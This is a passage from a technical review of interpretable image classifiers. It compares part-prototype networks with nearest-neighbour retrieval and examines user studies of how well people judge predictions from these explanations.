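| Deleting highlighted pixels | ProtoPNet, ProtoTree | Nothing, because the whole photograph is on display |
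| Noise outside the displayed box | ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, PIP-Net | Nothing, because no pixels lie outside |
| Consistency of body parts | The six networks of Huang and colleagues, and the three of Schlinge and colleagues | Nothing, unless the display marks parts |
| Planted square | ProtoPNet | Whether the vote changes when the square disappears |
| Hidden noise and JPEG marks | ProtoPNet | Whether the same neighbours return |
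| Changes of hue, shape and texture | ProtoPNet | Which property brings a neighbour closer |

Nauta and colleagues say their method suits any classifier that compares images by similarity. For kNN, one would shift the hue of the new photograph and record how much each neighbour's distance and the vote changed. One could then add a caption explaining that a neighbour was close mainly because of its colour.

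Retrieved cases would probably share the faults that Hoffmann and colleagues found, because a kNN's embedding comes from the same kind of network. Noise that changes latent patches can also change their average, and compression artifacts can make photographs from one source resemble each other. Averaging over 49 cells might weaken noise that affects only a few of them, but compression affects every cell.

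Repair might be easier if the embedding comes from a network trained on other data. Suppose half of the stored stop signs have a yellow square. The square is then linked to the label only through the stored photographs, so deleting those with the square breaks the link without retraining. If the network instead learned its features from the photographs with the square, its embedding may still give the square too much weight after they are deleted.

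## User experiments with part-prototype explanations

A crop that marks the right pixels may still not help the person looking at it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments on what people can do with explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into 19 studies of 50 people. Each study tested one kind of explanation on one task. For comparison, some participants saw heat maps instead of prototypes. These came from either GradCAM, which explains an ordinary network that has already been trained, or BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture.

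### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In HIVE's agreement task, participants see a bird photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rate how confident they are that the prediction is correct. Kim and colleagues left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
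|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. They were best at telling correct predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet's explanations and worst with ProtoTree's. Individuals varied a great deal. The share of wrong ProtoPNet predictions that people believed had a standard deviation of 36 points, so some people must have rejected most of them and others hardly any.

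The ProtoPNet result is weaker than it sounds. If a model classifies 80% of photographs correctly, which is about ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB, and people judge its predictions as they did in HIVE, about 68% of their judgments would be correct. Someone who accepted every prediction would be correct 80% of the time. The predictions people accepted would be slightly more reliable than the model's predictions overall (about 85% correct), but people would also reject more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

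Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of belief to confirmation bias, meaning that an explanation inclines people to think the prediction is right. The experiment can't fully establish this, because no group judged predictions without an explanation, and some participants may tend to say yes regardless of the explanation. Kim and colleagues compared the results with random guessing instead, because the species names were hidden and a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging.

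### Choosing among four explanations

Kim and colleagues treat the distinction task as their main test. Participants see one photograph with four predictions, each with its own explanation, and try to pick the correct one. A tendency to say yes does not help here, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model had classified the photograph correctly, participants chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 45.6% with BagNet and 71.2% with GradCAM.

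Those scores don't measure how well people catch the model's errors. For the heat maps, Kim and colleagues repeated the task with photographs that the model had misclassified, and accuracy fell to 26.4% for GradCAM and 32.0% for BagNet. They report no such test for the two prototype networks. GradCAM fell from first place to about chance, so a good score on correct predictions may not carry over to wrong ones.

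The ProtoTree task differed because people in pilot studies found the full decision path overwhelming. Participants saw all but the model's last two decisions, then made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. Their two yes-or-no answers led to one of four species. If people were equally good at both judgments and made them independently, a score of 33.8% means they got each one right about 58% of the time.

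Participants evidently understood how ProtoTree's path worked but could not tell whether a given patch was in the picture. After a short introduction, they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. Kim and colleagues also tried another version of the agreement task, in which participants picked the first step of ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. Participants scored 52.8% on this version and 53.6% on the original, and neither result is distinguishable from a coin toss.

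Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoPNet's explanations too. A full explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes, with their source photographs, heat maps, similarity scores and weights. Participants saw mainly the pairs of matched regions. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as those with heat maps. A fuller display might have helped participants or confused them.

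None of the 19 groups saw whole retrieved photographs, so HIVE cannot show whether people do better with part-prototypes or with retrieved cases.

### Whether people see the same resemblance

In both tasks, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched. For ProtoTree, these ratings barely correlated with the network's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues calculated rank correlations of −0.52 in the agreement task and −0.25 in the distinction task. They were looking for a negative correlation, presumably because the strongest match has rank 1, but neither result was statistically significant.

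The ProtoPNet result is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it appears. The published p-values, 0.12 and 0.49, match a sample of only ten data points, probably one for each rank among a species' ten prototypes. With so few points, a real but moderate correlation would usually not be statistically significant.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, provide better evidence. They compared six part-prototype networks on CUB, Stanford Cars and a set of ImageNet photographs in seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They criticise HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings, which different people use differently, and for showing ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover much more than the matched area. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a test without a mistake. Participants saw an outline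 around the area where activation exceeded 70%. They compared two displays at a time and could also answer "both" or "none".

In one experiment, participants judged whether the outlined patch of a prototype was a relevant, identifying part of its subject. In another, they judged whether a prototype and the region it had matched in a new photograph showed the same thing.

| Network | Prototypes accepted as good patches | Matches accepted as similar |
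|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

For every network, people accepted fewer than half of the matches, even though Davoodi and colleagues had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. People thought nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes made sense as patches, but they accepted only about a third of its matches.

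Davoodi and colleagues found a likely reason while preparing the experiments. They trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group of ImageNet animals, and it reached about 88% accuracy although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. To classify a photograph correctly, the network only needs the right class's prototype to be closer than the other six, so training can reward a match that lacks the close resemblance a viewer expects from "this looks like that".

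Rymarczyk and colleagues, who designed ProtoPool, ran their own user study. They report that its prototypes capture more salient features than those of competing methods, and attribute this to its similarity score, which penalises matches spread over the whole image. In the experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, however, people accepted slightly fewer patches from ProtoPool than from ProtoPNet, and far fewer than from TesNet.

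The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a patch can stand out without helping to identify the bird. The networks also differed, since Davoodi and colleagues used a small ResNet-18 backbone throughout, and their ProtoPool reached only 49.5% accuracy on Stanford Cars. But the designers' result does not seem to hold for prototype quality in general.

### Predicting what the model decided

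Davoodi and colleagues' last experiment tested whether people could tell from an explanation which class the model had predicted. It left out ProtoTree, whose branching structure did not fit the design. Participants saw the photograph and the ten most activated prototypes, in order. Each prototype was shown with its matched region, its confidence relative to the strongest match, and the number of its class instead of the name. Participants had to name the class number the model had predicted, and they earned a reward only if they did clearly better than guessing.

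Across 607 explanations, participants correctly predicted the classifier's decision 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet, 89.9% for Deformable ProtoPNet, 85.4% for SPARROW and 48.8% for ProtoPool. Each ProtoPool prototype belongs to several classes, so the display listed the top three class numbers for each one, which meant up to 30 numbers for ten prototypes.

Participants could score highly without seeing any resemblance. The instructions explained that the model picks the class whose prototypes are most similar and most frequent, so if eight of the ten prototypes carry the number 12, a participant can answer "12" without looking at the birds. The experiment therefore shows that people can read ProtoPNet's tally of evidence, but not that they understand why any prototype counts as evidence. People in the matching experiment had rejected most of ProtoPNet's matches.

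HIVE hid the activation scores, so people had to rely on the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues correctly object that this departs from how the model works. Showing the scores and class numbers represents the decision more faithfully, but it also lets people succeed without using the pictures.

#### Whether ten prototypes preserve the decision

A person can predict a network's decision from ten prototypes only if those ten contain enough information. Davoodi and colleagues therefore reran each network on CUB with only its most activated prototypes, from 1 to 100, and counted how often it gave the same label as the full network. With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet gave the same label for most images. ProtoPool did so for 12% of images with ten prototypes and 39% with 100, although it has only 202 prototypes in total.

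This test only removes the other prototypes, so it is less strict than the guarantee that Soria and colleagues calculate, which must hold for any scores those prototypes could have. ProtoPNet can therefore make most of the same decisions with ten prototypes and still need hundreds to guarantee a single decision.

The results for ProtoPool are harder to reconcile. Soria and colleagues found that 67 prototypes were enough on average to guarantee the model's label. If removing a prototype sets its score to zero, any list that guarantees the label should also preserve it in Davoodi and colleagues' test. Most decisions should then have stayed the same with 100 prototypes, but 61% changed. The two groups trained separate networks, and the one in the user study had a weaker backbone, which may explain the discrepancy. In both studies, the number of prototypes needed is too high for a display of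 ten.

Davoodi and colleagues showed participants only photographs for which the model's ten strongest prototypes were enough to produce its label. ProtoPool's 48.8% therefore excludes the 88% of CUB photographs that did not meet this condition.

### Naming a class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues gave fifteen people an easier task. Participants looked at the prototypes of one class and guessed which of ten classes the prototypes belonged to. The classes came from a 30-class selection of ImageNet with everyday objects such as snowmobiles, so participants needed no expert knowledge. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with 10% for random guessing.

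The classes were so different that participants could identify one from a single recognisable crop. Several of ProtoPNet's ten snowmobile prototypes show only background, but two show the whole vehicle. ProtoTree's prototypes do not belong to individual classes, so participants saw the prototypes along a path through the tree. Those early in a path apply to many classes. According to Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, the snowmobile path suggests an aeroplane until the last prototype, which contains snow.

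After learning the class, the same people rated how useful each prototype was for identifying it. They rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as totally useful. The 98% therefore applies to the prototypes as a set, in which a few good crops can make up for many poor ones. One good crop would help less on CUB, where a rival species may have almost the same head. The task also involved no new photograph or prediction, so it could not show whether anyone would notice a mistake.

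### Medical students and heart recordings

Song and colleagues tested whether the way a network learns its prototypes affects how people judge them. They used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and each prototype is a one-second stretch of a real recording. One model, ProtoSSL, first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs by treating two recordings of the same patient as two views of the same thing. It then assigns 14 of these prototypes to each diagnosis and projects them onto labelled recordings. The comparison model learned its prototypes directly from diagnostic labels, as ProtoPNet does.

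Seven final-year medical students, all trained in reading ECGs, each judged 20 cases covering four diagnoses. They did not know which model was which. For each case, they decided whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, and then whether it convincingly matched the patient's recording.

| | ProtoSSL | Model trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged good examples | 91.4% | 66.4% |
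| Matches judged convincing | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| Predictive performance (AUROC) | 0.881 | 0.900 |

AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The students preferred the explanations from the model that predicts slightly less well. Song and colleagues suggest that labels tend to lead a network to patterns that separate diagnoses, while unlabelled data tend to lead it to patterns typical of each diagnosis.

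That explanation is plausible, but the study does not rule out another. Unlike the comparison model, ProtoSSL had learned from a second, large collection of ECGs, and the extra data alone could have produced better prototypes. Song and colleagues trained a third model that used the second collection with labels, but the students did not judge it.

The students agreed modestly on single cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed more on the overall ranking. Every student accepted both ProtoSSL's prototypes and its matches more often than the other model's. This follows from the p-value of 0.0156 for each comparison, which is the lowest possible in this test with seven people and occurs only if all seven favor the same model.

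Both models had diagnosed all 20 cases correctly, so the students never saw a convincing match that supported a wrong diagnosis. A doctor would most need to resist the explanation in that situation. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as acceptability, not clinical usefulness.

### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

Most recent user studies accompany a new method and compare it with a few others. The most informative here is a pilot in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), because it measured several abilities in the same people. The paper introduces IsoPartFormer, a network designed to base its explanations only on the regions they display. Thirty-three participants saw explanations of bird classifications from IsoPartFormer, two other part-based classifiers or a heat-map method. With IsoPartFormer, they most often identified the true species and predicted the model's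 decision, and their confidence best separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The difference from PDiscoFormer, another part-based network, was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The sample was too small to settle whether faithful explanations are also more usable, but the result justifies a larger experiment.

*EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to trained networks, includes a version of the agreement task. On ImageNet and CUB, participants agreed with the model's correct predictions significantly more often than chance. This result alone is weak evidence against overconfidence, since someone who believed every prediction would also agree with all the correct ones. In a second study, participants saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and told them apart better than chance. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to choose between an explanation from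 the most activated classes and one from random classes. This task is probably easier, because a random class is rarely as similar to the correct class as the runner-up is.

The largest recent study, in *DisParQ* (2026), had 120 participants. They rated whether a prototype showed the same part each time and tried to pick from four options the part the model would retrieve. The median participant finished all 42 questions in under nine minutes, about 12 seconds per question, so the study measures first impressions more than careful inspection. *PiPS* (2026), which explains how a network divides a picture into objects, collected 26 usable sets of ratings of explanation quality.

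*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) asked users to repair a ProtoPNet trained on CUB photographs to which misleading patches had been added. Users had to find and remove the prototypes that had learned to respond to these patches. The answer key listed 27 of the 1,509 prototypes, based on an inspection of each prototype's crop and its three most similar training patches. However, the stop-sign experiments by Gautam and colleagues showed that prototypes with clean-looking crops can also respond to a planted shortcut, so a user could remove all 27 and leave part of the fault in place.

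In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flagged prototypes that seemed to mix two concepts and sorted each one's patches into two groups. The method then split each prototype along those groups, and the users judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent. This method fits prototypes to a person's own idea of a part, but the experiment did not test whether that helps the person judge predictions.

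### Why the results differ

The toy network from the beginning shows how the same display can succeed at one task and fail at another. It classified a bird as a redcap and displayed a matching redcap head and wing. Suppose the bird is actually a barwing with an unusually red head.

Someone can name the class correctly by recognising the two crops as parts of a redcap, or predict the model's decision correctly by answering that it chose the redcap. But the display gives them no reason to doubt that decision, because it doesn't show that the barwing was a better match for the wing.

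People can predict 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions and still believe more than half of its wrong ones. Someone who predicts a model perfectly and trusts it will make exactly the same mistakes. To catch a mistake, a person needs either knowledge of birds that the model lacks or an explanation that is less convincing when the model is wrong. Most of HIVE's participants were not bird experts, and they did not have the species names, so they could rely only on the explanation.

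Results also depend on the alternatives people must choose between. One distinctive crop is enough to tell a snowmobile from nine unrelated objects, while HIVE's distinction task asks people to compare four explanations for birds that may look alike. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 98% and 54.5% for ProtoPNet. People accepted ProtoTree's prototypes as good patches nine times out of ten, but ProtoTree did poorly on both tasks, so approval of individual prototypes poorly predicts how well people can use them.

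Approval of explanations in general is no better a guide. HIVE's participants said they would switch from a model with explanations to one without them only if the second were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. They therefore valued explanations most where mistakes do the most harm, although explanations had seldom helped them spot mistakes in the task they had just done. After the task, they also rated their understanding of the method at 3.8, close to "good", and lowered the rating to 3.5 when they saw their scores.

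## Whole images against matched parts: accuracy and user experiments

None of the part-prototype experiments above showed anyone a whole retrieved photograph, so we can't tell from them whether people do better with whole cases or with parts. A cleaner test would keep the stored photographs and change only how the classifier compares them and what the display marks. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues came close to this with three classifiers that all retrieve training photographs. One is the plain kNN described at the start, and the other two also match patches.

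### Reasons to compare parts and reasons to compare wholes

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue for comparing parts because a new case may resemble different old cases in different respects. In the toy example above, the best matches for the new bird's head and wing come from photographs 2 and 5, the two stored photographs least similar to it as whole images. A comparison by parts can use both, and it also shows the viewer where to look.

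A whole photograph has context that a crop lacks, such as a bird's posture, proportions and size next to a twig. Part scores can also leave out how the parts fit together. ProtoPNet keeps each prototype's highest score wherever in the picture it occurs, so a photograph with a redcap's head on one bird and a redcap's wing on another could score as high as a photograph of a complete redcap.

Showing a whole photograph also avoids the risk of choosing the wrong region. The deletion tests showed that crops often miss the pixels responsible for a score, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* argues that existing part-prototype networks localise to the entire image, whatever their displays suggest. If that is right, a crop makes the computation look more precise than it is.

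### Errors caused by the background

Context can also mislead the classifier. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, kNN labels an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute because the picture shows clouds in a blue sky, like many photographs of parachutes. Both patch-matching classifiers get it right by relying mostly on patches of the animal. But patch matching can still be misled. When a centipede appears against a strong red background, kNN and one of the patch-matching classifiers both call it a lionfish.

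A viewer would spot these mistakes at once, since the retrieved photographs show parachutes and fish. On CUB, an error caused by a shared background is harder to notice because the neighbours are birds too.

The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often matching patches helps. A better guide is accuracy on a test set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a small pasted sticker designed to make a network predict "toaster". In the example shown, the sticker causes kNN to misclassify a picture of a hen, but doesn't affect a patch-matching classifier's answer. Over the whole set, though, kNN is 59.30% accurate and the patch-matching classifiers reach 59.43% and 59.86%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 55.04%, so most of the resistance to the sticker comes from voting among stored photographs.

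### What patch matching does to accuracy

The two patch-matching classifiers, which re-rank kNN's 50 nearest photographs by five pairs of patches, differ in how they find the pairs:

- EMD-Corr gives each of the 49 cells in both photographs an importance weight. It then works out the cheapest way to move the weights of one photograph onto the other, where moving weight between two dissimilar cells costs more. The five pairs that carry the most weight determine the ranking.
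- CHM-Corr uses a separate matching network to find the patch of the stored photograph that corresponds to each patch of the new one. It discards unimportant patches and ranks by the five most similar pairs that remain.

Neither can rescue a species that has no photograph among the 50, because re-ranking only changes the order of that shortlist. These are the accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues report:

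| Test photographs | Features learned from | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ImageNet | not tested | 54.72% | 60.29% | 53.65% |
| CUB | iNaturalist | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| Artworks of ImageNet objects | ImageNet | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | ImageNet | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |

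With generic features, EMD-Corr is 5.57 points more accurate than kNN on CUB. Comparing parts does not by itself produce this gain, since CHM-Corr also compares parts and is slightly less accurate than kNN. With features learned from wildlife photographs, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr are both less accurate than kNN. A plausible reason is that a network trained on wildlife already responds mostly to the animal, so patch matching has little to correct. The small gains on artworks and sketches are consistent with this explanation, since those pictures differ from the photographs that the network learned from.

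EMD-Corr's accuracy depends heavily on its importance weights. When Nguyen and colleagues gave every cell the same weight, accuracy on CUB fell from 84.98% to 79.72% with wildlife features and from 60.29% to 53.47% with generic ones, below plain kNN in both cases. Comparing parts improves accuracy only if the classifier picks the right parts. The weights come from comparing each cell of one photograph with the whole of the other, so even this method depends on whole-image similarity.

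EMD-Corr reaches 85.42% accuracy on CUB with wildlife features when it compares all 2,401 pairs, and limiting it to five pairs lowers that by less than half a point. Nguyen and colleagues chose five partly because, in early trials, nine or more pairs made the picture too crowded to read and three gave people too little information.

Replacing CHM-Corr's automatically chosen patches with body parts that bird guides recommend, such as the beak and tail, lowered accuracy from 83.27% to 81.54% with five parts and to 82.27% with all 15 that CUB marks. The automatic patches evidently contain useful information that the standard body parts miss. Some of these patches lie on the background, so a patch that helps the classifier may look irrelevant to the person reading the explanation.

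Patch matching is also slow. For 1,000 CUB photographs, kNN takes about 10 seconds, while the re-ranking step takes 32 minutes in EMD-Corr and almost two hours in CHM-Corr.

A better embedding can raise accuracy by much more than the difference of about one point between these methods. *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage* reports 79.8% on ImageNet for a kNN that needs no fine-tuning after pretraining, five points above the kNN in the table.

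### Judging predictions with whole neighbours and with marked patches

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the displays on 709 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants first had to pass a short qualifying round without a mistake. Each then saw 30 photographs, one at a time, with the model's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. About half of the labels were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

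Each dataset had six groups of about 60 people. One group judged an ordinary ResNet-50 with no explanation. The kNN group saw up to five whole neighbours from the predicted class. Two groups saw the neighbours that EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr retrieved, with boxes around the five matched patches in each photograph, and two more saw the same kind of display without the boxes.

The table gives the results on CUB. Values in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's overall scores and acceptance rates where it doesn't report them.

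| Display | Judgments correct | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.50% | 41.2% | 89.9% |
| kNN, whole neighbours | 64.75% | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.12% | 35.4% | 92.9% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.64% | 50.3% | 84.9% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.72% | 38.8% | 92.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.72% | 53.5% | 86.0% |

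Users did significantly better with both displays that had boxes than with any display without them. Hiding the boxes removed the gain, so the gain did not come from better-chosen neighbours. This comparison is the most valuable in the experiment because it changes only whether the display marks parts, while the classifier, the stored photographs and the number of items on screen stay the same.

People shown plain kNN neighbours accepted two thirds of the wrong predictions, more than people shown no explanation. In one example, both kNN and CHM-Corr misclassified a Sayornis, a small flycatcher, as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked patches rejected it.

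Nguyen and colleagues suggest that kNN misleads people because it retrieves photographs that look like the new one overall, whether or not the label is right. They also found that the five neighbours it retrieves resemble one another more than the other classifiers' neighbours do. They measured this only on photographs where every kNN user had failed and every CHM-Corr user had succeeded, so the finding may not hold for other photographs. Another suggestion is that a box on a patch of background makes people doubt the prediction, in which case visible matching errors would help viewers.

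#### Better judgment or more suspicion

The boxes made people reject more predictions, both wrong and correct. With CHM-Corr, they raised the rejection rate by about 15 points for wrong predictions and about 7 for correct ones. A higher score could therefore mean that people had become better at telling the two apart, or only that they rejected predictions more often in a test where half the predictions were wrong.

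Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these possibilities, measures the ability to discriminate as

d′ = z(share of wrong predictions rejected) − z(share of correct predictions rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a person rejects both kinds equally often, their d′ is 0, however suspicious they are.

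For CHM-Corr, the rates in the table give a d′ of 1.17 both with and without the boxes. For EMD-Corr, they give 1.04 with the boxes and 1.09 without. On this measure, the boxes changed how readily people said no but had little effect on how well they told right predictions from wrong ones. The kNN display had the highest value, 1.35, compared with 1.05 for no explanation. These figures are rough because they pool people with different habits and depend on an assumed shape for people's uncertainty, but they cast doubt on the claim that marked patches helped people see which predictions were wrong.

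Whether suspicion pays depends on how often the model errs. On ordinary CUB test photographs, about 15% of predictions are wrong, far fewer than half. If people rejected each kind of prediction at the rates above, 1,000 photographs would turn out like this:

| | kNN, whole neighbours | CHM-Corr, boxes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions caught | 48 | 89 |
| Wrong predictions missed | 97 | 78 |
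| Correct predictions rejected | 32 | 117 |
| Judgments correct | 87.1% | 80.5% |

The order of the two displays is reversed. A user who accepted every prediction would be correct 85.5% of the time with kNN and 83.3% with CHM-Corr. The kNN group would do slightly better than that, and the CHM-Corr group slightly worse. CHM-Corr's display would still be the better choice if missing an error were more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, as it might be in medicine. People might also become less suspicious once they noticed that errors were rare.

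A computer can do the same job without people by accepting its own label when its confidence is above a threshold and rejecting it otherwise. With a well-chosen threshold, this was correct for 87.40% of CUB photographs with kNN and 85.48% with CHM-Corr. Nguyen and colleagues then calculated the accuracy if people judged only the photographs on which the model was unsure. It fell to 86.66% with kNN and rose to 86.25% with CHM-Corr. Suspicion is more useful on these photographs because a larger share of the model's predictions is wrong.

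#### Everyday objects and different errors

On ImageNet, which has many familiar objects, the group without an explanation did best. It judged 81.56% of predictions correctly, against 75.76% with kNN, 78.87% with EMD-Corr and 77.23% with CHM-Corr. Showing the boxes made no significant difference. People can recognise familiar objects such as tow trucks without help, so similar photographs add little and may mislead them. In one case, ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled a tow truck a cab. Everyone without an explanation rejected the label, while half of those who saw EMD-Corr's retrieved photographs accepted it.

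These comparisons between classifiers have a serious confound, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Each group judged a different model's predictions, so it saw different photographs and different mistakes. ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet may be easier to spot, whereas a kNN mistake nearly always comes with several stored photographs that resemble the new one, because that resemblance caused the mistake. The group without explanations could therefore have done better because its model's mistakes were easier to spot, because it saw no misleading explanations, or both. The confound hardly affects the comparison between showing and hiding the boxes, since those groups judged the same classifier.

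Even the group without explanations saw whole training examples. Before each CUB trial, every participant saw six typical photographs of the predicted species, and before each ImageNet trial, three photographs and a one-sentence description. The kNN group saw extra examples chosen for their similarity to the new photograph, and on CUB these mainly made people more willing to accept the label.

### Neighbours against heat maps

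An earlier experiment avoided the confound by using one classifier for everyone. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested several kinds of after-the-fact explanation, each with about 30 people. They reported that whole nearest neighbours were more useful than either heat maps or no explanation.

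Those neighbours played no part in the predictions, so they were less faithful than the ones in the 2022 experiment, yet they helped people, while the faithful ones on ImageNet seemed to hinder them. Taken at face value, these results suggest that explanations can be usable without being faithful. But the confound could also explain why the two results differ, and we can't tell from the 2022 experiment whether it does.

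The earlier result also doesn't show whether people need whole cases. A heat map marks regions of the new photograph and shows no training example, so the neighbours could have outperformed heat maps because they were whole images or because they were examples. HIVE compared part-prototypes with heat maps and found mixed results that depended on the task and on whether the prediction was correct.

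### One neighbour from each likely species

All the displays in the 2022 experiment showed neighbours from the predicted class only, so they left out close rivals such as the barwing in the toy example. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours), instead showed the nearest photograph from each of the most probable classes.

The method starts from an ordinary trained classifier and leaves it unchanged. It takes the ten most probable species and retrieves the nearest training photograph of each. A second network, the comparator, looks at the new photograph beside each retrieved one and gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether they show the same species. The final score of a species is

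final score = classifier's probability × comparator's score

One photograph of a lazuli bunting shows how this can correct a mistake:

| Species | Classifier's probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The classifier prefers the indigo bunting, but the comparator finds that the photograph doesn't match that species' nearest example, so the lazuli bunting wins.

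#### Accuracy on birds, cars and dogs

Nguyen and colleagues collected accuracies for many example-based classifiers, all with ResNet-50 backbones. Stanford Dogs, the third dataset here, has 120 breeds. Several figures come from other groups' papers, so small gaps between rows may reflect differences in training.

| Classifier | What it compares | CUB | Stanford Cars | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
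| kNN | whole stored photographs | 85.46% | 87.48% | 85.56% |
| EMD-Corr | wholes, then patches | 84.98% | 87.40% | 85.57% |
| CHM-Corr | wholes, then patches | 83.27% | 85.03% | 85.59% |
| ProtoPNet | learned part-prototypes | 81.10% | 85.31% | 76.40% |
| Best other part-prototype network listed | learned part-prototypes | 87.00% | 90.20% | 85.40% |
| PCNN's re-ranking | one stored photograph per likely class | 88.59% | 91.06% | 86.31% |

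Plain kNN beats ProtoPNet on all three datasets. It trails the best part-prototype network by 1.5 points on birds and 2.7 on cars, and matches the best on dogs. The best network on birds and cars is ProtoKNN, a hybrid described below that also uses stored photographs. ImageNet includes dozens of dog breeds, so the kNN's features were probably well suited to the dog task. Comparing whole photographs evidently doesn't reduce accuracy much when the features are good.

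PCNN's lead is harder to explain. The method compares whole photographs, but its comparator has layers in which cells of one photograph interact with cells of the other. These layers add little accuracy, since the comparator scored 87.72% on CUB with them and 87.31% without them when it alone ranked the ten species. Training on pairs of similar-looking species matters more. Replacing these with pairs from random species lowered the full method's accuracy from 88.59% to 86.55%.

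The method also works with fewer stored photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues kept ten randomly chosen photographs per species at test time, accuracy on CUB fell only from 88.43% to 88.19%. Those 2,000 whole photographs equal the number of part-prototypes in ProtoPNet, but the comparison is not quite fair because the classifier and the comparator had both learned from the full training set.

The PCNN paper includes one test on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than ResNet-50. Re-ranking raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 on CUB from 82.40% to 88.45%. The comparator, which Nguyen and colleagues had already trained with ResNet-50, scored 87.66% by itself when choosing among the transformer's ten most likely species. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding a second, well-trained network. The test does not show how kNN or part-prototypes would perform with the transformer's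 own features.

#### What the extra species did for people

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers from their university for the user experiment. All of them judged the same classifier's predictions on CUB, which removes the confound of the 2022 experiment. One group of 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted species. The other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely species, so both groups saw five whole photographs.

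| Display | Judgments correct | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours, predicted species | 54.55% | 22.28% | 90.99% |
| One neighbour from each of five species | 64.58% | 49.31% | 79.78% |

The gap of 10 points is slightly inflated because the first group had more wrong predictions (53% of trials, against 50% in the second), which people are much worse at judging. If both groups had had the same share, the first would have scored 56.6% and the gap would have been about 8 points.

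As with the boxes, some of the gain comes from greater suspicion, but here people also became better at discriminating. The rates give a d′ of 0.58 for neighbours from one species and 0.82 for neighbours from five. This makes sense, because a viewer who sees only Caspian terns can't know that the elegant tern looks almost the same. Seeing both species lets the viewer compare them.

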